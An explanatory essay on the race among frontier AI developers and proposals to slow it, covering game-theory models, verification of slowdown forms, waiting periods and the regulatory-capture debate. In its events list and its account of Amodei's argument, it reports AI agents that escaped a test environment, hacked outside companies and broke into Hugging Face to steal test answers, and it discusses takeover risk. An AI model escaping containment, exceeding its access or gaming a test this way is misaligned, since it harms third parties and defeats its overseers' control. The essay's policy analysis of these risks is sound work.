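# The race among frontier AI developers and the verification of agreements to slow it

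## Background: the developers, what they compete for and what a slowdown agreement is

The frontier AI race is the competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The competitors are a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, and behind them the governments of the United States and China. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. During 2026, many people who run or work for these companies said in public that the pace may have to slow, and that no company can slow down alone. A slowdown agreement would commit several developers or states to limiting how fast or how far AI capability advances, but none is in force.

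### The competitors and their two races

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. All five signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026, together with the chip designer Nvidia, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. These five developers mostly sell access to their strongest models and keep the models themselves private. Several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, release many of theirs as open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify them. A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, whereas it can shut down one that runs only on its own service.

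In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) counts two "barely controlled" races, one between around five companies ("perhaps just two—at most a dozen") and the other between the two superpowers. The competitors in each race stand to win different things, though people often treat the two races as one. Companies compete for customers, investors and a few hundred elite researchers. States compete for influence over technical standards, access to new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage, according to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). In either race, the prize is what a competitor gains by being ahead, beyond what it would have if level or behind. That can be much smaller than the total value of AI, since a company in second place still has a business and a country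 in second place can still use the technology. A lead is the number of months by which one developer reaches a capability before a rival.

The races also have different remedies. A government can impose a limit on every company in its territory. Companies that tried to agree on such a limit among themselves could run into legal trouble, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that he expects some forms of coordination to need government support. No authority stands above the US and Chinese governments, so a limit on both countries would require an agreement that each can verify for itself.

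In practice, the race between states has been a reason not to restrain the race between companies. In March 2026, Ferguson recounts, the White House asked Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI. In May, President Trump postponed an order on voluntary review of new models, saying it could hinder the American lead over China. The version he signed on 2 June asks some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release. Ferguson, by contrast, argues that a détente between the superpowers would take pressure off the companies. Xinhua's list of what the two governments have agreed so far, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a bilateral AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, but no limit on development.

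### How compute becomes capability

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, chips pass text or other data through the model, measure how wrong its predictions are, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Later stages reward the model for completing tasks. Engineers count the work in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for the first stage is six FLOP per parameter per word fragment of training data, so a model that uses 200 billion parameters on each of 50 trillion fragments takes about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, does perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 20,000 of them would need nearly three months for this stage.

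Prediction error falls fairly smoothly as training compute grows, so developers are willing to pay for the next, larger run before they know exactly what the resulting model will be able to do. Better methods also let a developer reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. Researchers find those methods by running experiments, which use the same kinds of chips as large training runs and running models for customers.

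Installed compute grows slowly because so much has to be in place first. Ferguson lists advanced chip plants, lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon), electricity, the electricians and other skilled workers who build data centres, and financing from capital markets. A new chip plant alone takes years to build. Local opposition also blocked or delayed at least 48 data-centre projects in 2025, by one count Ferguson cites. A developer therefore cannot answer a rival's advance by doubling its compute within the quarter, but it can quickly move chips it already has from serving customers to research. A party that wanted to break a slowdown agreement would likewise have to work largely with chips it had already installed or hidden.

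### Automated AI research

AI researchers repeatedly propose a change to a model or a training method, write the code, run an experiment and interpret the result. In automated AI research, AI systems carry out these steps with little human help. Coding is the most automated step so far. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies, although four years earlier they could hardly produce one coherent line. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that the share at Anthropic had passed 80% by June 2026.

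If the research produces a model that is better at research, the next round goes faster, and so on. This feedback is called recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of this feedback.

Simple arithmetic shows why people fear that automating AI research could make progress jump suddenly rather than just speed up. Suppose AI does its share of the research ten times faster than people did. With half the work automated, research as a whole goes only 1.8 times faster, because the human half takes as long as before. With 90% automated it goes 5.3 times faster, and with 99%, 9.2 times. Much of the gain comes late, as the last human steps are automated. A fixed stock of chips could limit the acceleration, because an experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week still needs them however fast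 an AI system wrote the code. Nobody has established how much this would slow things down. The AI company employees who signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) concede that the size of the speed-up is hard to predict, but argue that there is a "real risk" that it outruns people's ability to understand or control the results.

A jump of this kind would make a lead more valuable to competitors. A three-month lead is a modest advantage when progress is steady, but it could be a very large one if those three months bring what used to be two years of progress.

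### Two games

Game theory can help analyze whether competitors in this position can hold back. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is stable, but it need not be good for any of the players.

Abraham and colleagues, researchers at RAND, model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the country that reaches artificial general intelligence first receives 10 and the other receives 2. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning and an average payoff of 6. If only one speeds up, its chance of winning rises to three in four and its average payoff to 8, while the other's average payoff falls to 4. Whenever at least one country speeds up, both also incur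 a shared penalty that represents the added risk of catastrophe.

With a shared cost of 1, the payoffs are as follows, Country 1's first in each cell:

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1 speeds up | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If Country 2 holds back, Country 1 gets 7 by speeding up and 6 by holding back. If Country 2 speeds up, Country 1 gets 5 by speeding up and 3 by holding back. Speeding up is best for each country whatever the other does, so both speed up and get 5, though each would get 6 if both held back.

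Raising the shared cost to 3 gives a different game:

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Country 1 speeds up | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and who each go after a rabbit if they doubt the others. Holding back is now the best reply to a rival that holds back (a payoff of 6 against 5), and speeding up is still the best reply to a rival that speeds up (3 against 1). Both holding back and both speeding up are therefore equilibria, and which one the countries reach depends on their confidence in each other. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt once the shared cost exceeds what a country gains by speeding up alone, which is 2 with these numbers. In general, the RAND model is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*, where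 *A* and *B* are the payoffs for coming first and second, *x* is the restrained country's chance of winning against an accelerated rival, and *c* is the shared cost.

Much of the dispute over slowing down is about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Axios calls it "the classic prisoner's dilemma". *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that it is a stag hunt, using a simplified choice between building superintelligent AI and not building it. If nobody builds, the payoff is zero. If one side builds alone, it wins *W* with probability 1 − *p* and suffers a catastrophe of size *D* with probability *p*. Building alone then beats mutual restraint only if (1 − *p*)*W* > *pD*, or *p* < *W*/(*W* + *D*). Someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good should therefore see a stag hunt once the chance of catastrophe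 exceeds 10%. If catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. One reader objected that winning could be worth far more than these ratios assume to an individual leader who expects AI to cure ageing, which would raise the threshold.

Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt affects what an agreement would need. In a prisoner's dilemma each party gains by cheating even if it is certain the others will comply, so the agreement needs penalties. In a stag hunt each party needs assurance that the others will comply, so verification may be enough. The two sides also have to see the danger alike. Suppose Country 1 puts the shared cost at 1 and Country 2 puts it at 3. Country 1 speeds up whatever Country 2 does, so Country 2's best reply is to speed up too, even though it believes the race is a stag hunt.

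The RAND model makes the questionable assumption that the shared cost is the same whether one country speeds up or both do. Under that assumption, a country that holds back alone gains no safety. If a second country speeding up adds to the danger, restraint is worth more than either table shows.

### Forms a slowdown can take

Pacing means deliberately advancing the frontier more slowly than developers could, without necessarily stopping. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposes speed limits on self-improvement. Proposals restrict different things, so the parties would have to see different things to know that others were complying. Verification is the means by which they check.

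| Form | The rule | What the other parties would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | No new frontier training for a set time, or until the parties meet set conditions | Where large groups of chips are, and that none is training a frontier model |
| Cap on training runs | No run above a set number of FLOP | How many chips each run uses and for how long, and whether several small runs are parts of one large one |
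| Cap on research compute | At most a set share of a developer's compute goes to research | The developer's total compute, and which work on it is research and which is service to customers |
| Waiting period | A set number of days before a new model helps build the next, or before the next training run starts | When training really ended and began, and what the company used the model for in between |
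| Capability threshold | No model above a set level of ability without agreed safeguards | Honest test results for the strongest models, including unreleased ones |

A pause is probably the simplest of these to verify, since any large training run violates it, but it is also the most demanding. A cap on training runs is milder and becomes less effective as better methods let developers get more capability from the same FLOP. A cap on research compute most directly limits automated AI research. It is hard to verify because an AI system writing code for a customer and one writing code for its developer's next experiment can run on identical chips and perform much the same arithmetic. Waiting periods are also hard to verify, because outsiders can tell when a model was released but not when it was completed. A capability threshold addresses the danger itself, and depends on testers having full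 access and on test results reflecting the models' full capabilities.

The last three forms all require outsiders to see what happens inside a company. The first step in Amodei's plan is meant to make this possible by giving outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access to each frontier developer.

### Events of July to November 2026

- 21 July: OpenAI discloses that its AI agents escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, as Axios reported.
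- 28 July: More than 1,100 employees of frontier developers publish *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support work on tools for slowing automated AI research.
- 12 September: Amodei calls for a slower pace, and leaders of other AI companies join in, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.
- 23–25 September: During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agree to set up the AI dialogue and the incident channel.
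- 29 September: Five frontier developers and Nvidia sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Basu describes as formalised self-regulation.
- 11 November: US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects competition with China to continue alongside shared testing methods, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
- 30 November: Amodei outlines legislation to pace the frontier and announces that Anthropic has delayed training its next model.

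## The case for a common, verified limit on speed

Many people who build frontier models say they would slow down if their rivals did, but that none of them can do it alone. In a passage quoted in Stephen Downes's commentary on Amodei, Anthropic said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation it thinks is missing. People who hold this view conclude that a limit on speed can work only if it binds every competitor at once and each can check that the others obey it.

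In June 2026, Anthropic was already arguing that AI companies, itself included, should prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). Part of its evidence that this might happen soon came from inside the company. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, and Anthropic adds that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable.

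### The July statement

In July, *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by AI company employees, asked only that the US government back an international effort to create "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. It did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they don't want a pause but do want the option of slowing later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

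The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later passed 1,300. Several signers direct research at competing companies, among them Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen at OpenAI, Jared Kaplan at Anthropic and Shengjia Zhao at Meta. Amodei also signed, as did Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Signers who added comments did so in a personal capacity, so their comments do not commit their employers.

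Their reasons differ more than the shared text suggests. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" in which nobody is willing to stop unilaterally. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who has spent three years evaluating what models can do, called the recent pace of progress a shock. Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI on misalignment (AI systems pursuing something other than what their developers intended), worried that competition between countries leaves less and less margin for error. Laura Weidinger of Google focused less on catastrophe, writing that a technology as transformative as electricity should come with assurances about governance, safety and the public interest, and that a "mindless race" prevents this.

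John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. In game theory, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Players in a stag hunt need that kind of confidence in one another to cooperate.

A public statement can provide only some of the assurance a rival needs. In RAND's stag hunt, even a country that intends to speed up does better if its rival holds back, so it has reason to call for restraint, just as a sincere country does. The rival can't tell the two apart from their statements alone, which is why advocates of a limit insist on verification. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

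### Amodei's September argument

When people proposed a slowdown in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Models were too weak to deceive, cheat or hack in any significant way, so studying them for these dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such failures, and researchers can learn from them. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend it on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend).

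Besides recursive self-improvement, an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July persuaded Amodei. OpenAI's escaped agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that a more capable group of agents, just as badly misaligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, within 6 to 12 months. He gives no calculation to support this.

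His plan begins with evaluators inside each company, a step Anthropic committed to unilaterally. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, especially China.

The middle step is limited because, as Amodei accepts, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Beyond that point, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Suppose alignment needs 18 more months and the lead is six months. A rule that binds only American companies could then provide only six of the 18 months. The other 12 would have to come from Chinese participation or from a longer lead, which is one reason Amodei wants to keep export controls.

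*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that support came within hours on 12 September. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details needed work. Berkowitz noted that the companies had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant, and suggested that endorsing safety might be their only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

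David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the call for a slowdown was another bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. His challenge has some force. One company slowing down alone may achieve little, but four doing so together would achieve more, although antitrust law might prevent them from coordinating.

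In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A speed limit can benefit whoever is ahead because it makes catching up harder.

### The proposed law

By 30 November Amodei was asking for legislation. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, as quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). A developer would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and every frontier developer would have to host embedded evaluators. After a defined administrative process, the government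 could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

Two more of Amodei's proposals are relevant to the charge of regulatory capture. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have complied with the law, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company seeking only to protect itself would probably want the opposite on both points. Sacks replies that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, but firms making many small custom models cannot. How much that matters depends on whether the law applies to those firms.

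The most novel provision is a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding, but not to restrict ordinary uses of AI in research.

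To see why this acts as a speed limit, suppose the existing model would need 180 days to help produce the next one, and a newly finished model would make the work twice as fast. Using the new model immediately, the job takes 90 days. If the developer must wait 60 days before using the new model for this work, the old model does a third of the job in that time and the new one does the rest in another 60 days, for a total of 120 days, a delay of 30. If the new model makes the work ten times as fast, the job takes 72 days instead of 18, a delay of 54. A wait of *W* days delays the job by *W*(1 − 1/*s*) days, where *s* is the speed-up from the new model, as long as the old model could not finish the job during the wait. The rule therefore slows development only slightly while AI contributes little to it, but the delay grows much larger as self-improvement takes off.

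However, the delay cannot exceed *W* per generation, so the total delay depends on how many generations remain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). These figures are medians of wide distributions, and they rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. A rule that covered only large jumps in capability would give developers a reason to advance in small steps.

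Even under those assumptions, the initial waiting period provides much less time than the year or two Amodei hopes for. The rest would have to come from longer waits or the government's power to block models.

Amodei still rejects a general pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that developers could not build it safely.

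### From preparing to stopping

Supporters of a common limit disagree about when it should begin and how strict it should be. IFP, an innovation policy think tank, wants the government to prepare now but impose restrictions only later, if at all. It finds empirical evidence that developers are moving towards fully automated AI research, but thinks people understand much less about how far that would speed up progress or what risks it would bring. Full automation might only continue the existing trend. IFP therefore proposes thresholds for the most dangerous kinds of automated research. If a developer crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to safety work or to serving customers. AI could still improve much faster under this rule than it does today.

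OpenAI's leaders want a different kind of limit. VandeHei and Allen report that in a memo on 30 November, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing. He differs from Amodei mainly over how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, which makes an international agreement close to essential.

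Some employees also want to go further than their companies. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger stayed, and believes the company is trying its best. VandeHei and Allen report that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely.

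The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks AI developers should stop, not just slow down. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible choice is to stop. After Anthropic announced that it would try a 14-day waiting period on its own models, he likened the offer to slowing to 85 km/h (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The analogy assumes that the driver learns nothing about where the edge is by driving on. Amodei, who argues for continuing, assumes the opposite, that researchers learn to make stronger models safe by studying them.

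### The charge against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, led the release of *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI "first" while warning that it could escape human control. They also say the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

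*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development, also signed, so the signers hold different views on how fast AI should develop.

Twelve days after the statement appeared, Amodei defended the strategy it attacks. In this strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy it. He says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in it. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being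 ahead also speeds up the field. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that a company can set an example from second place, and that if Anthropic's own safety standards are inadequate, getting rivals to match them does not justify accelerating the race.

A company can race while asking for a common rule without being hypocritical. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who sincerely wants mutual restraint still does best to speed up until a binding agreement exists. An insincere player would behave the same way, so neither Anthropic's racing nor its warnings show whether it is sincere. Lobbying is better evidence, because it shows whether a company supports binding rules when a legislature is about to adopt them. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, made this point about OpenAI, which he said had tried to weaken or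 defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

### What the view depends on

The case for a common, verified limit rests on several factual claims, and some of its supporters need only part of the list:

- Rivalry drives the pace. If developers would spend as much without rivals, because they expect such large returns, a common rule would cost them something they want to keep.
- One developer's restraint achieves little, because others fill the gap.
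- The countries under the rule have a long enough lead over everyone outside it. The faster open-weight models catch up, the less time a domestic slowdown can buy.
- Outsiders can check compliance, including the use of AI for research inside a company.
- The other parties can discover a violation and respond before the violator gains a decisive advantage.
- Researchers can turn extra time into safer systems, and a year or two is enough. Lifland accepts the first half of this and rejects the second.
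- China would join, or the United States could slow down usefully without it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent denies both: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as Axios reported.

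## The case for keeping the lead

Some opponents of a slowdown agreement take the dangers of AI as seriously as its supporters do. They conclude that the United States should stay well ahead of China, because only a long lead would give it time to be careful at the most dangerous stage. Other opponents worry that limits on speed would protect the largest AI companies from competition, or would delay economic growth and medical cures.

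People often combine these arguments. The a16z Show opened an interview with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen by blaming regulation for weak productivity growth, then warned that Chinese open models trail American ones by only months and that regulators' response could determine which country wins. Slowing could help China without helping large companies, or the reverse, so each claim needs its own evidence.

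### The argument from a margin of lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in 2024 in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a US-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, enough even to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before it could use them. He does not calculate how years of lead in AI would become decades of lead in weapons,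 and armies would still have to build and test the weapons.

Aschenbrenner argues that it matters who builds superintelligence first. A dictator with loyal robotic police and soldiers would no longer have to fear a coup or a revolt, so the regime could last indefinitely. He says he prefers democracies more because they can correct their mistakes than because their values are right.

In his view, a treaty would not solve the problem because one party could too easily race ahead in secret and win before the others responded ("breakout"). The arms control agreements of the 1980s were stable because each superpower kept thousands of nuclear warheads, so a secret crash programme could not have overturned the balance. An AI treaty would be more like disarming almost to zero while weapons technology was changing fast. This reasoning holds only if a few months' advantage is decisive and a cheater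 could stay hidden for that long.

Aschenbrenner wants a coalition of democracies to build up a long lead and give up parts of it when safety requires, perhaps by delaying for six months in the middle of the most rapid progress. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology in return for a share of its peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference. The slowdown he favours would come late, while the coalition was ahead, and would not rely on China's word. He acknowledges that a rival that sees the leader about to gain a permanent advantage has a strong incentive to attack the leader's data centres before that happens.

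### Spending a lead

Suppose that in month 0 a developer reaches a level of capability at which it wants to stop for six months of safety work. Its rival keeps going at its usual pace.

| Rival's position at month 0 | Rival reaches the same level | Leader's position when it resumes in month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months behind | Month 24 | 18 months ahead |
| 8 months behind | Month 8 | 2 months ahead |
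| 2 months behind | Month 2 | 4 months behind |
| 24 months behind, but steals the model in month 1 | Month 1 | 5 months behind |

If the leader pauses for *P* months while its rival keeps working, its lead shrinks from *L* months to *L* − *P*. With a two-month lead, it can do only a third of six months' safety work before the rival catches up. The leader also has to know how long its lead is. If its best estimate is four to eight months, a six-month pause could leave it anywhere from two months ahead to two months behind.

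The last row explains why Aschenbrenner emphasizes security so heavily. He estimated in 2024 that better algorithms could soon be worth as much to American developers as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but thought a spy could pass on the essentials in a one-hour call. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped Chinese developers from evading chip export controls and from training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones (distillation). Anthropic would itself profit from weaker competition. Such a lead depends on governments protecting it, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check of his 2024 forecasts, found the forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Export controls, for instance, became looser than he had expected.

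A country's lead can also allow a longer pause than a company's. Suppose American company A is two months ahead of American company B, and both are eight months ahead of China. If A pauses alone, B catches up in two months, but if a law makes both pause, they can stop for nearly eight months before China catches up. The argument for keeping a lead therefore also supports domestic regulation.

### Whether a domestic slowdown would help China

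Opponents of slowing AI development who argue that it helps China need evidence that a rule would slow American developers more than Chinese ones, and that China would not slow down as well. The effect depends partly on the rule. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* points out that limits on large training runs would slow the United States, while incident reporting need not slow anyone. Restrictions on publishing research and model weights could slow foreign developers more than American ones.

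In *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026), the AI Futures Project argued that a rule aimed only at American developers would also slow China. The group estimated the American lead at about four to eight months, but attributed much of China's progress to distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. If American development stopped, China would have less to distil or steal, and the group estimated that it would need about a year to catch up.

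These figures imply that China's progress depends heavily on American work. If China's pace fell by a share *d* once American progress stopped, China would close a gap of *L* months in *L*/(1 − *d*) months. For this to take 12 months, *d* must be one-third if the gap is eight months, and two-thirds if it is four. If *d* were only a tenth, China would close a six-month gap in less than seven months.

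Several things would have to be true for the estimate to hold:

- Chinese developers could not easily replace American ideas with their own. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, supports this. It describes a Chinese strategy of using smuggled chips and stolen advances to stay one or two years behind instead of four or five.
- Models already on sale would not be enough for China to catch up quickly. A pause would leave them available to distil, and distillation is most useful to a developer that is still behind. The slowdown would therefore be greatest if the best American models were ones that companies had not released.
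- American companies would use the time to improve their security. Lifland and colleagues think current defences could not keep out a determined state, so China might obtain superhuman AI right after an American company built it. Pacing while rushing to improve security might even lengthen the lead.
- The US government could see China catching up and let its own companies speed up again in time.

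The lead in models may also matter less than Aschenbrenner thinks. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, China hopes to win by putting weaker AI into robots, drones and missile targeting before the United States does. A slowdown in American research would not stop American companies and armed forces from deploying the models they already had.

Amodei shares Aschenbrenner's view that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also wants to restrain China and supports three bills to do so, including one on chip security. Lifland and colleagues accept that a domestic slowdown could gain only about a year, but think an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

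### Four ways to slow down at home

Lifland and colleagues propose four options for the US government. The easiest is to order a temporary pause in improving frontier models, including unreleased ones, by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. They see this as a stopgap while the government prepares something better.

The next option would let research continue on a small share of each company's compute. At least 70% would go to serving customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check the shares. They would not have to judge whether an experiment was about safety, because the company would have to publish the results and nearly all the code. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would therefore fund the work alone but share the benefit with its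 competitors. Even so, the group assumes that safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. Publication would also help Chinese developers, and serving more customers would give them more outputs to distil, so this option partly works against the group's own answer on China.

Alternatively, the government could bar companies from using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after its training ended, much longer than Amodei's 60 to 90 days. The public would usually get a model before its developer could use it to build the next one.

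The most ambitious option is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would require it to stay below, say, 1% a month. In an example with three companies, the group supposes that going at full speed carries a 75% chance of AI takeover, and that this rule could cut it to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies each running a 1% monthly risk would together reach about 42% after 18 months and 60% after 30, so the ceiling would have to be lower for a longer slowdown. In August, the group considered this the ideal system if a government could run it well. By December, Lifland was arguing that it was not yet the right way to pace AI development and preferred caps on research compute.

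The group is confident that strict pacing should begin at about the point where companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to begin strict pacing now, but all would start trying milder versions.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks's charge against Amodei predates the pacing plan. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. In March 2026 he explained that he meant a system in which companies need permission from Washington to release models or sell chips abroad. He also allowed that Anthropic's motives might be ideological, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). This strengthens his argument, because a sincere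 company can still propose a rule that shuts out its competitors. The charge can be assessed by looking at which companies a rule covers, what compliance costs them, and whether it makes it harder for smaller companies to catch up.

David Sacks objects to a bill, which he says Anthropic wrote, that would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. He says this threshold is about 100 times below the frontier, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. A training run at the threshold takes about 7 million chip-hours on H100s, or $14 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A frontier run would cost about $1.4 billion at the same price. If compliance cost $10 million for each model, it would add about 70% to the cost of the smaller run and less than 1% to the cost of the larger one.

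A higher threshold would meet much of this objection. Sacks wrote in October that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A fixed threshold would still cover more companies each year as computing became cheaper, so it would have to rise with the frontier. Amodei says Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", according to Fortune (2026). His waiting period would do this if it applied only to models well beyond the current frontier, since smaller companies could keep catching up while the leaders waited.

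Sacks would rely on product liability instead of government approval, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harms they could be made to pay for. It works poorly for a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay damages that exceed its assets.

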